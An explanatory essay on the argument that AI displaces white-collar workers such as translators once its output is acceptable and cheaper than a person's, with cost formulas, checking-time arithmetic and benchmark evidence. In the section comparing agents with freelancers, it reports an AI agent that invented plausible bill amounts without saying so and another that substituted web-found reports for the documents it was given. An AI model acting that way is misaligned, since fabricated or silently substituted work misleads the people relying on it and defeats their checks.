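# Good-enough AI and white-collar jobs: the cost-threshold argument and the professions it reaches first

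## The argument and the terms it uses

The cost-threshold argument is that AI displaces a white-collar worker once it does a task acceptably for less than the worker costs, which can happen long before AI does the task as well as a good professional. White-collar work here includes translation, bookkeeping, legal drafting and much of what doctors do at a desk.

Dalibor Cicman, the founder and chief executive of GymBeam, a Slovak company that sells sports nutrition online across Central and Eastern Europe, said in a public discussion that the company had let 42 translators go because of AI. *GymBeam nahrádza prekladateľov umelou inteligenciou*, an item by the reader johny on the Czech technology site Root.cz, reports the remark and Cicman's claim that GymBeam serves the European market with about 700 people, while competitors of similar size employ 3,000 to 5,000. The item doesn't give a price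 or compare quality. But even if the AI's description of a protein powder is clumsier than a translator's, the shopper still learns the flavour, weight and dose, and buys the tub. Because the translator charged a fee and the AI description costs almost nothing, a firm in that position has little reason to go back to translators.

Buyers sometimes admit that they are choosing worse work because it is cheaper. In April 2023, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a copywriter who had just lost their biggest client, a marketer, to ChatGPT. According to the copywriter, the client knew that the AI's work wasn't nearly as good but said he "can't ignore the profit margin".

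### The five premises

Getting from one retailer or one marketer to a claim about whole professions takes five premises.

1. Firms give a task to the cheapest method that yields acceptable output.
2. For many office tasks, AI's full cost, checking included, is below the wage.
3. The acceptable standard is often below what a good professional delivers.
4. Cheaper output does not raise demand enough to re-employ the hours saved.
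5. Professions differ in how many of their tasks qualify and in how freely buyers may choose AI, and these differences set the order in which AI reaches them.

The first three claims are that tasks move from people to machines. The fourth is that people end up with less work as a result, and the fifth is about the order in which this happens. Someone can accept the first three and reject the fourth, which is roughly the position of many labour economists.

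Premise 1 depends on the term "acceptable output", which means work that the buyer will take and pay for, even if a professional would have done it better. What counts as acceptable varies with the use. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone, who once received a machine-translated health insurance document in which "HIP's asthma program" (HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan) had become, in Spanish, a programme for asthma of the hip. No insurer would knowingly accept that. She also recalls a public notice that compared water pollution to rubber duckies. The toy is an American icon, and a literal Spanish version struck her Mexican colleague as bizarre. When Livingstone recently gave both phrases to ChatGPT, it got the insurance plan right but translated the duck comparison literally, so the grammar was correct but the metaphor was lost. Many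 buyers would still pay for a translation with that kind of flaw.

The "full cost" in premise 2 includes checking and correcting the AI's work. Livingstone mentions GlobeScribe.ai, a British company that offers to translate a novel by AI for $100. If a publisher then hires someone to check the translation against the original and correct it, the full cost is $100 plus that person's wages and whatever the publisher spends on having the machine redo passages. The cost threshold is the point at which the full cost per acceptable result falls below the cost of having a human do the work. For some tasks, checking makes up nearly all of the full cost, so even a very cheap model can fail to reach the threshold.

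The cost of human labor can also change. A worker who faces a cheaper machine may accept lower pay to keep the task, losing income but not hours. *Are Translators Necessary* (2025), an essay in Latin American Literature Today, describes a similar pattern in the translation trade before chatbots. Agencies introduced software that suggested wording from past translations, later forced translators to use it, and cut per-word rates, arguing that the work now went faster. The essay objects that the tools also trained translators to settle for "good enough".

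Premise 3 extends the argument to tasks that AI still does worse than good professionals. If AI already matched them on a task, the first two premises would be enough. Where AI falls short, the argument depends on how many buyers wanted the better version in the first place. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* describes the translation market as a set of separate sub-markets, such as video games, legal documents, and installation instructions for mountain bike parts. Each needs context that the document doesn't contain. Clients who care about quality pay extra for an experienced human who has that context, while many others will accept lower quality to save money. Premise 3 is a claim about how large that second group is, and it could easily be true in one sub-market and false in another.

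Premise 4 is ambiguous because "re-employ" could mean within the same profession or anywhere in the economy. If translators lose half their hours and retrain as nurses, the premise is true on the first reading and false on the second. The claim about white-collar jobs requires only the first reading, while a forecast of mass unemployment requires the second, which is much harder to defend. In the theory set out in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a technology's effect on employment depends on how far it automates work, how much more consumers buy when prices fall, and whether new tasks appear. The premise covers only consumer demand, so a critic could also accept it and still reject the conclusion by arguing that new tasks will appear.

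Work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo makes premise 4 more plausible for mediocre AI than for brilliant AI. They argue that automation only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, which economists call so-so automation, displaces those workers without making anyone much richer. Marginal Revolution's *Beware the Mediocre Robots!* summarizes the point in a few lines.

The two parts of premise 5 can work against each other. A profession may consist largely of tasks that AI does acceptably and cheaply, yet change slowly because the law requires a licensed person to sign the result. By contrast, a shop that needs a product page in Hungarian can use an AI translation without anyone's permission.

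### Jobs as bundles of tasks

All five premises are about tasks, not whole jobs. A task is one unit of work with a recognisable output, such as a reconciled bank account, a translated page or a letter to a client. A job is a bundle of tasks.

An older approach, which goes back to Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, treats the whole economy as one function that combines capital and labour, with technology raising their output. The key quantity in such a model is how easily firms can substitute one for the other. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues illustrate the two ends of the scale with self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, and autopilots, which make pilots more valuable. The model can't show which of a cashier's or pilot's tasks the machine takes over.

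Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) breaks the production function into many separate steps. A firm can carry out each step with workers or, once someone has invented the machine, with capital. It adopts the machine only where wages are high enough to make the switch profitable, so the same machine can spread in a rich country and go unused in a poor one. Premises 1 and 2 build closely on this idea.

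*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, argues that computers replaced people in routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules, whether a clerk or a machine operator performs them. Computers made people more productive in other tasks, above all in solving unfamiliar problems and in complex communication. This division protected most professionals for decades. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), Autor explains why, using the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Nobody can write down all the rules for drafting a persuasive brief or choosing a treatment for a cancer patient, so nobody could program a computer to do either. AI learns from examples and does not need such rules. Autor therefore considers it the reverse of earlier computing, and this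 is why the argument about automation now extends to lawyers and doctors.

The task view also shows how automating part of several jobs can eliminate one of them. Suppose five people in an office each spend a fifth of the week on invoices, and AI takes over that work. None of their jobs has been fully automated, but the five now have only four jobs' worth of work between them, and a manager who can share out the remaining tasks may employ four people. If the tasks can't be shared out, perhaps because each person knows different clients, all five may stay, with a day a week free for something else.

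It follows that most jobs are divided between automation and assistance. Automation means that the machine does the task, and assistance means that a person does it faster or better with the machine's help. People can describe the same workflow either way. In a dispute that French outlets reported in December 2025, translators' groups alleged that Harlequin's French division was ending its contracts with translators and sending the work to an agency called Fluent Planet. Their statement, as relayed by 404 Media's *HarperCollins Will Use AI to Translate Harlequin Romance Novels*, describes automation, with the agency putting the novels through a machine translation system and people then checking them. The publisher described assistance in its reply to Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026), saying that it was only running tests, that no Harlequin collection had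 come from machine translation alone, and that the agency uses experienced translators who rely on AI tools for part of their work. The two sides disagree about facts, including whether the contracts are ending, but much of their disagreement is about which word to use. The word hardly matters to the cost-threshold argument, which depends on how many hours of human work the publisher still pays for.

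### Displacement, exposure and price elasticity

"Displacement" refers to those hours, the paid human hours that a task or job loses because a machine now does the work. Unemployment is the number of people who have no work and are looking for some. The copywriter in Willison's quotation had just signed up as a driver for the delivery service DoorDash. If the deliveries came through, the copywriter would not count as unemployed, even though all of that copywriting had been displaced. Layoff figures also leave out freelancers who lose work this way, because a client who stops sending work has not laid anyone off. A recession, meanwhile, can raise unemployment without any displacement.

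Exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Most forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from a measure of exposure, but a high score doesn't predict job losses, though readers often assume it does. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that the prevailing measures assess whether automating a task is feasible and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. Of the five premises, an exposure score bears only on what AI can do. It leaves out AI's full cost, the buyer's standard, the demand for the output and the law, so two occupations with the same score could have quite different futures. The score also combines tasks that AI would take over with tasks where it would only help.

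Premise 4 depends on the last term, price elasticity of demand. This is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a one percent price cut brings in two percent more orders, the elasticity is 2.

A made-up example shows what it does. Say AI cuts the human time in a translation from ten hours to four, and competition pushes the price down in the same proportion, by 60%. For translators to keep all their hours, buyers must order two and a half times as many translations as before. With an elasticity of 1 over the whole price fall, they do exactly that. With an elasticity of 0.5 they order about 1.6 times as many, and translators lose more than a third of their hours. With an elasticity of 2 they order more than six times as many, and translators end up with two and a half times the hours they started with. In general, if *h* is the share of human time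 per translation that remains, *p* the new price as a share of the old, and *e* the elasticity, then

new hours ÷ old hours = *h* × *p*^(−*e*)

Discussions of "more demand" tend to omit two cases that the formula covers. In the first, the price falls less than the hours do, perhaps because the agency keeps part of the saving, and an elasticity of 1 is no longer enough to keep total hours from falling. With *h* at 0.4 and *p* at 0.6 (a price cut of 40%), the break-even elasticity is about 1.8. In the second, the machine takes over the task entirely, so *h* is zero and no elasticity is high enough to restore any hours of it. Any re-employment must then come from the other tasks in the bundle or from other work.

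### Where people disagree

Some people expect AI to displace white-collar workers quickly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that a significant share of entry-level jobs might disappear and unemployment might rise quickly, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report. Others expect AI to reorganise work. Autor, for example, argues that AI is a tool that extends expertise, so workers with basic training could take on decisions now reserved for doctors and lawyers. A third group doubts that AI's output is adequate. Blaščák (2026) writes in *Umelá inteligencia v Amerike stráca povesť kata* that firms which laid people off are finding human experience harder and more expensive to replace than they had expected.

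The doubters dispute premises 2 and 3. Autor mainly disputes premise 4, though he says explicitly that his thesis is a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast. His thesis is also less reassuring for elite professionals than the title of his essay suggests. He wants AI to weaken doctors' hold over medical care and lawyers' hold over documents. Even in the outcome he considers good, a lawyer could lose hours of work to a less expensive person using AI.

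The technology journalist Brian Merchant, who fits none of these camps, describes a power struggle in which employers use AI as leverage to deskill and destabilise their staff. His account in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) draws on interviews with hundreds of workers. If he is right, pay can fall in a profession where AI never crosses the cost threshold, as long as workers believe it might.

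## When it pays to give a task to AI

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, write the cost threshold as a rule. They take a task that a person finishes in one hour at a wage of *w*. The firm gives the task to AI when

(*p* × *k* ÷ *γ*) + (*w* × *v*) ≤ *w*

The first bracket is the cost of compute, the computer processing the AI uses. *k* is the amount of compute the task requires, including retries, *γ* is the AI's efficiency (doubling it halves the compute needed), and *p* is the price of one unit of compute. The second bracket is the review cost, where *v* is the hours a person spends checking and correcting for each acceptable result. Esposito and Zhang assume that both methods produce the same accepted output, so only cost matters. The rule is premise 1 in symbols, and premise 2 is that many office tasks satisfy it.

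Subtracting the review cost from both sides gives *p* × *k* ÷ *γ* ≤ *w* × (1 − *v*). In words, the compute may cost no more than the wages it saves. Solving for *k* gives a cutoff, *K*:

*K* = *γ* × (1 − *v*) × *w* ÷ *p*

Tasks that need no more compute than *K* go to the AI, and people keep the rest. Cheaper compute and more efficient AI both raise *K*. Higher wages also raise it, as in Zeira's model.

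Review time limits how much any of this can help. For a one-hour task at a wage of $50 an hour, with 12 minutes of checking (*v* = 0.2), compute can cost up to $40 before the person becomes cheaper. With 54 minutes of checking, it can cost only $5. Once checking and correcting take as long as doing the task, even free compute wouldn't save money.

The rule values the reviewer's time at the worker's wage, but in an office the reviewer often earns more. If an accountant earning $75 an hour has to check work that a bookkeeper earning $25 an hour used to do, 20 minutes of checking costs as much as an hour of the bookkeeper's time. In Esposito and Zhang's model, compute also gets more expensive as more firms automate, which lowers the cutoff for all of them.

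### Success rates and checking time

Esposito and Zhang include failed attempts in *k* and *v*, but this made-up example shows them separately. A task takes a person an hour and costs $50. An AI attempt costs $1, and checking it takes a person 12 minutes, which costs $10. If the result is bad, a person does the task by hand.

The firm pays $11 each time it tries the AI, plus another $50 whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability *s*, the expected cost is 11 + 50 × (1 − *s*), which is below $50 when *s* is above 11 ÷ 50, or 22%. So an AI that fails three times out of four still saves the firm an average of $1.50 a task. If checking takes 40 minutes instead of 12, the firm pays about $34 before it knows whether the work is usable, and the AI must succeed about 69% of the time for the firm to break even.

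In general, the success rate the AI needs is the cost of an attempt plus the cost of checking it, divided by the cost of having a person do the task.

| Checking time | Success rate needed if an attempt is free | If it costs $1 | If it costs $10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| 12 minutes | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| 40 minutes | 67% | 69% | 87% |

When an attempt costs $1, making it free hardly changes the success rate the AI needs to be worth using, while halving the checking time from 12 minutes to 6 nearly halves it. For tasks like this one, the threshold therefore depends almost entirely on checking time. Compute also matters once an attempt costs $10 or more, as it does for some of the agents discussed below.

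If the AI fails, the firm could also run it again instead of giving the task to a person. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the break-even rate is still 22%, but the firm saves more above that rate. At a 50% success rate, the average task costs $36 with a human fallback and $22 with retries. Attempts aren't independent in practice, since a model that has misread a document once will often misread it again, so the actual average cost is probably between the two.

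Crossing the threshold displaces very little work at first. At a 22% success rate, people still spend about 59 minutes per task, 12 of them checking and the rest redoing failures. At 80%, they spend 24 minutes. Most of the displacement comes from improvements after the AI crosses the threshold. These figures hold only if the checker catches every bad result, and a single missed error can cost more than the AI saves.

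The time a person spends waiting for an AI agent is another human cost. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, a 2026 paper on reasoning effort in AI agents, values that time at $33.54 an hour, the mean US wage, and finds that it can cost more than running the agent. A person who does something else in the meantime avoids much of that cost, though switching back and forth also takes time and effort.

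### Agents against freelancers

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares people and AI agents on the same 16 tasks. AI agents are programs that carry out a job over many steps with little supervision. The tasks included checking attendance data, modelling stock prices and designing a logo. The researchers hired three freelancers for each task through Upwork.

The freelancers charged $24.79 a task on average. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 a task when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. If failures were obvious, the two versions would need to succeed 4% and 10% of the time to be cheaper than the freelancers. If checking each task cost half the freelancer's fee, the required success rates would rise to 54% and 60%.

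The agents' success rates were between 32.5% and 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports it was given and searched the web for reports instead. The spreadsheet looks finished, so a reviewer can catch the invented amounts only by opening the bills, which means doing a good part of the original task.

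Some freelancers also delivered more than the instructions required. Two of the three who built a web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent built one for laptops only. It is unclear whether the buyer would have paid extra for that.

The freelancers could use AI themselves, so their working times give a rough measure of *v*. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. Those who relied on it for a whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug its output. That corresponds to a *v* of about 1.2, at which AI wouldn't save money even if it were free.

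This evidence is limited, though. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI, and three-quarters of those used it only for single steps, so roughly three freelancers automated a whole task. Wang and colleagues add that these may have been less skilled workers. The success rates are also out of date, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The price gap and the need to check the output against the source for invented data are more durable.

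Another trial suggests that splitting a task between a person and an AI can save time when the AI can't do all of it. An agent called Manus had failed a data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. When a person gathered the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

### Fixed costs and scale

Esposito and Zhang's rule covers the cost of each task and assumes that the firm already has the systems it needs. If it doesn't, they note, the savings over time must also pay for those systems. In the $50 example, an AI with an 80% success rate saves $29 a task. Suppose the firm spends $100,000 connecting the AI to its files and testing it. The firm recovers the money after about 3,450 tasks, which takes 16 months at 50 tasks a week and 13 years at five a week.

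The best-known estimate of how much this matters comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 MIT study by Svanberg, Li and colleagues. They studied computer vision, AI that interprets images, because its costs were better understood than those of language models. They identified 414 tasks in US businesses that computer vision might do, asked people familiar with the work how accurate a system had to be, and estimated the cost of a system that accurate. The tasks worth automating at that cost accounted for only 23% of the pay for all 414.

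Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their work, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year. In the study's base case, a vision system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over its assumed five-year life, at a 5% discount rate, the system would cost about $2.9 million before data and computing and save about $64,000. The bakery would need more than 200 bakers to break even. The study calls this break-even size the minimum viable scale.

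They also assumed that the AI had to match human accuracy, reasoning that a firm would fire a worker who did worse. Premise 3 rejects that assumption, but the share rose from 23% to no more than 33% when they relaxed the accuracy requirement, or cut data or engineering costs within the range they tested. A system that makes more mistakes still needs engineers to build it. Even with free data, free computing and an engineering bill of $165,000 plus maintenance, the share reached only 49%.

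Sharing a system between firms makes a much bigger difference. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, puts the share at up to 88% if providers sell systems across whole industries at competitive prices.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a successor study, models firms that can choose how much of a task to automate. It uses a late-2023 survey of 3,778 people to find out how often workers make mistakes on each vision task. The study finds that about 11% of the pay for vision work is worth automating when every firm has to build its own system. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. The two studies model costs differently, so the fall from 23% doesn't show a trend over time.

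Partial automation is the most economical choice at this scale because accuracy gets steadily more expensive. The labour an AI saves is roughly proportional to the uncertainty it removes, but each further gain in accuracy takes more data, more training and a larger model than the one before. In one calculation, a small system that sorts images into two categories replaces 80% of the human labour. Raising this to 91% takes four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times larger. The firm should stop where the next improvement costs more than the labour it would save, and leave the remaining work to people. In radiology, for instance, the AI might cut a long list of possible findings to a few, from which the radiologist chooses.

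Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run too. Their figures support this for single firms but not for shared systems. If all firms in a narrowly defined industry share one system, tasks accounting for 96.7% of the pay become worth automating. If the whole economy shares it, the figure is 99.6%, nearly all of it through full automation. The economy-wide figure is an upper bound because it assumes that one system would suit every employer with nominally the same task.

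Language models are closer to the shared case. OpenAI and its competitors have already paid to build them and spread the cost over many customers, so a shop can buy one translated page without building anything. The Brookings article argues that general-purpose models are still expensive to adapt to each use, a step it calls the last mile. This step may be a paragraph of instructions for a product description, but for insurance claims it means connecting the model to customer records, deciding which claims a person must see, and testing the whole system. A small insurer may never recover that cost.

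### The cost of running the models

AI providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. At that price, translating a 1,000-word page costs well under a cent. In October, Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that public indexes of token prices had fallen sharply in recent months.

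*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by 71% a year, but the average price buyers pay falls by only 17%. Existing models keep their list prices, and buyers move to newer ones that offer more for the money. Buyers therefore get much of the gain as better output rather than lower bills.

Newer systems also use far more tokens per task, so AI may be getting more expensive where it is most capable. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, examined data from METR, a group that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete. He divided the cost of running each agent by the time a person would need for the same work. Per hour of human work, GPT-5 cost about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, the latter matching the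 rate for the human engineer in METR's data. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at the limit of its ability.

Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and he warns that the figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high. His method may also overstate costs because it divides a budget large enough for the hardest tasks an agent completes by the length of a typical task, on which the agent spends less.

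Costs at the frontier were even higher in later tests. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, put the average cost at $10.80 a task at June 2026 prices. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) put it at $48.41. The new version's tasks include rebuilding the financial model for a company buyout and working through four legal matters with about 600 documents.

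The price rise isn't like-for-like, because the new version has more tasks, tests a different set of models and gives agents three hours instead of 90 minutes. Later hours cost more because an agent resends the history of its work at every step. The third hour took 51% of all spending and the first took 18%. The cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was run on both versions, rose from about $21 a task to $68.

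GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, cost $397 a task on average, almost six times as much as Sol under the same conditions. It completed 37 of the 77 tasks, and Sol completed 32. Including failures, Astra cost $838 for each task it completed, which would buy about 17 hours of human work at $50 an hour. These estimates use list prices and ignore the discounts available for resent text, so actual bills would be lower. Still, the cost of compute is clearly not negligible here, and Astra would save money only on tasks that take a person days or need an expensive professional.

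A firm could avoid much of this expense by stopping attempts sooner. Between 83% and 99% of the spending on each model went to tasks it never completed. According to the benchmark's half-hourly checks, Astra finished 34 of its 36 successful tasks within the first hour. Stopping it then would have lost two successes but saved the two most expensive hours of every failed attempt.

Choosing a slightly weaker model can save even more. On the long research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the best score, 0.790, at $89.90 a task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. A buyer who can accept the lower score saves about four-fifths of the money. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long professional computer work, found that token costs rise steeply as agents approach full completion. The last few points of accuracy also cost the most in computer vision. This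 pattern gives firms a reason to let people finish the job.

Record benchmark scores can overstate what AI can do at an affordable price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that progress is slower when spending on each test is held fixed. The effect was strong for graduate-level science questions and much weaker for software repairs and competition mathematics.

Firms haven't always done this arithmetic before buying. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said the company had used up its AI budget for the year in four months. It now caps AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that 93% of respondents to one McKinsey survey said they had gone over their AI budgets, and a fifth of respondents to another said running costs had led their organisations to limit AI use.

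In the short run, this counts against premise 1, since a firm that accidentally overspends on AI isn't choosing the cheapest method. The caps suggest that firms correct the mistake once they see the bill. If an employee's time costs $50 an hour, Uber's $1,500 pays for itself if AI saves that employee 30 hours a month.

Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios for *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) that his team's compute costs far more than its employees. But his team does deep learning research, where computing is a large part of the work, so its compute bill is weak evidence of what it costs to have AI draft a letter or reconcile an account.

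## What counts as good enough

Premise 3 is that buyers often accept less than a good professional would deliver. "Good enough" can mean what a professional would sign, what the buyer accepts, or what serves the buyer's purpose.

Suppose a retailer uses AI to translate the fitting instructions for a mountain bike handlebar into Finnish. A Finnish translator wouldn't sign the result, because several sentences are clumsy, but the retailer accepts it and customers can still fit the handlebar. Now suppose the AI also changed a tightening torque of 5 newton metres to 50. The retailer, who reads no Finnish, accepts that too, and a customer cracks the handlebar. So a buyer can accept a translation that doesn't do what the buyer needs it to do.

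Premise 3 concerns only the gap between the professional's standard and the buyer's, because that gap decides who gets the work. The translator loses the same hours whether or not the customer ends up in hospital. Whether switching to AI was a good idea depends on what the work is for, and buyers often find out late or not at all.

### Satisficing and the low end of the market

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely look for the best option, because finding it takes time and information they don't have. Instead, they set a minimum and take the first option that meets it, which Simon called satisficing. A retailer who satisfices on translations won't pay extra for quality above the minimum, so a human translator can't win the work back from AI by translating better.

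The marketer who replaced his copywriter with ChatGPT is a slightly different case, because he knew the copy was worse. Such a buyer might return to a human writer if one charged less or if bad copy reduced his sales. Simon also thought that people raise their minimum standard when good options are easy to find. If AI makes competent copy plentiful, some buyers may want more than competence, which would weaken premise 3 over time.

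*The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), by the Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen, describes how cheap, inferior products spread through a market. Established firms improve a product until it exceeds what many customers need. A newcomer then takes the low end of the market with a cheaper, worse product, and the established firms are often glad to leave because the low end earns them little. The newcomer improves its product and moves upmarket. American minimills, which make steel from scrap, started with reinforcing bars, which builders bury in concrete, so a rough finish doesn't matter. They later moved on to beams and sheet steel.

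On this account, product descriptions are to translation what reinforcing bars were to steelmaking, and a translator who moves to harder texts only delays competition from AI. The comparison is weaker where buyers can't measure quality. A builder can test a steel bar before using it, but a retailer can't check Finnish instructions without paying someone who reads Finnish.

### The cost of undetected errors

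The adoption rule counts the time people spend on checking but leaves out the errors they miss. With those included, AI still pays if

extra missed errors per task × cost of one missed error ≤ saving per task

The errors are "extra" because people make mistakes too, and only the difference matters.

In the $50 example, an AI that succeeds half the time saves $14 a task. If each missed error costs $1,000, the AI still saves money as long as it adds fewer than 1.4 missed errors per 100 tasks. If each costs $100,000, the limit is about 1.4 per 10,000 tasks. Half of this AI's attempts are bad, so if people doing the same tasks made no mistakes, the checker would have to catch about 97% of the bad results in the first case and 99.97% in the second.

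Checking whether an AI meets the stricter limit is also hard. A firm would have to examine about 210 finished tasks and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.4 per 100. For 1.4 per 10,000, it would need about 21,000 tasks. A manager who tries an AI on 50 examples and finds no errors has learned very little about how often it makes a rare, expensive mistake.

The firm also compares the saving with its own losses, which may be only part of the damage. If customers bear $900 of each $1,000 error and the firm saves $1,400 per 100 tasks, it breaks even at 14 extra errors, which do $14,000 of damage in total.

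### Single-try and consistent accuracy

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often a model stays right when a question is repeated or slightly changed. Its 544 questions are simple for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models was asked every question six times.

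The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four variants in a group four times. On this measure the five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, so a buyer who compared only single-try scores would badly underestimate the difference.

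If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time. The top models do much better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. A firm can find the consistent failures by testing and give that work to people. Retrying or comparing several answers can help with the others.

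But a test on similar work may miss the problem. Among the top 12 models, in most groups where a model failed at all, it failed on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. Similarly, an AI that reads three invoice layouts perfectly could misread a fourth.

Many of the wrong answers would also be easy to overlook. An AI judge classified about 40% of the failures as off by one or wrong in a single element, though a second judge put this at 32%. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong.

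These error rates don't apply to ordinary office work, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. The benchmark also doesn't show that people are more dependable. People working with only pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, which is worse than the best models, and nobody tested whether they would be right every time. But people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and reading text in images, which people found easy, was among the models' weakest areas. A firm that replaces a clerk with AI may therefore get fewer errors overall, but some may be in places its checkers have never had to look.

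### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, with repairs as a leading example. After a car repair, the driver knows that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Much professional work is similar. A client rarely learns whether a tax return claimed every allowance, or whether a contract that nobody disputed would have held up.

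With most products, buyers who switch to something worse notice and switch back. This doesn't happen with credence goods, because buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. A company that replaces a careful bookkeeper with an AI that makes more mistakes may get accounts that look just as tidy for years. Continued use of AI in these markets is therefore poor evidence that it meets buyers' needs.

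The same ignorance can keep buyers paying for quality they don't need. A professional who both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution has a reason to recommend more than the client needs, and the client can't tell. Some buyers who switch to AI will therefore save money and lose nothing they needed. Others will be making a mistake, and outsiders can't tell the two groups apart. Often the buyers themselves can't either. Licences and liability rules protect buyers partly for this reason.

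### The verification bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become the main limit on what AI can usefully do. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and AI systems learn more. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. The range of work that AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones:

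| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. Work in the top right cell crosses the cost threshold only if the firm skips the checking. Catalini and colleagues predict that many firms will skip it, because each firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. A firm has less reason to check for the $1,000 error, for example, if its customers pay nine-tenths of the cost.

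Catalini and colleagues warn that using a second AI to check the first creates false confidence, since the two may share blind spots. Kelly and colleagues' results lend this some support. In 83 of the 122 groups where at least two models failed, a single variant accounted for at least half of the failures. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle. A second model would still catch some errors, but fewer than its own accuracy suggests.

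The forecast is theoretical and may exaggerate how much checking depends on people. Ordinary software can compare a ledger with a bank balance or run a program's tests, and it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. A firm can also check a sample instead of every result. Neither method helps much in judging whether a contract suits the client, and sampling can easily miss rare, ruinous errors.

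Even where checking AI's work is affordable, someone has to choose to do it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or pass on the AI's result unchecked. In their illustrative settings, the employee gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The employee gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12.

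Working by hand earns the employee an average of 4.5 points per task, minus the effort. Delegating without checking earns 3.1 points and takes no effort. An employee who is bad at checking therefore switches from doing every task by hand to delegating every task once the effort exceeds 1.4 points. Delegating only some tasks is never better, because each delegated task brings the same gain or loss. If the effort is 2.5 points, delegating leaves the employee 1.1 points better off per task, but the employer's payoff falls from 6.75 points to 4.9.

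Checking ability also has a tipping point, at about 0.35 on the model's scale with the same settings and an effort of 1 point. Just below it, an employee does everything by hand, and just above it, the employee delegates everything and checks it fairly thoroughly. Good checkers can make AI valuable to the employer. At an ability of 1 and an effort of 2.5 points, the share of tasks done correctly rises to 80% and the employer's payoff to about 8.5.

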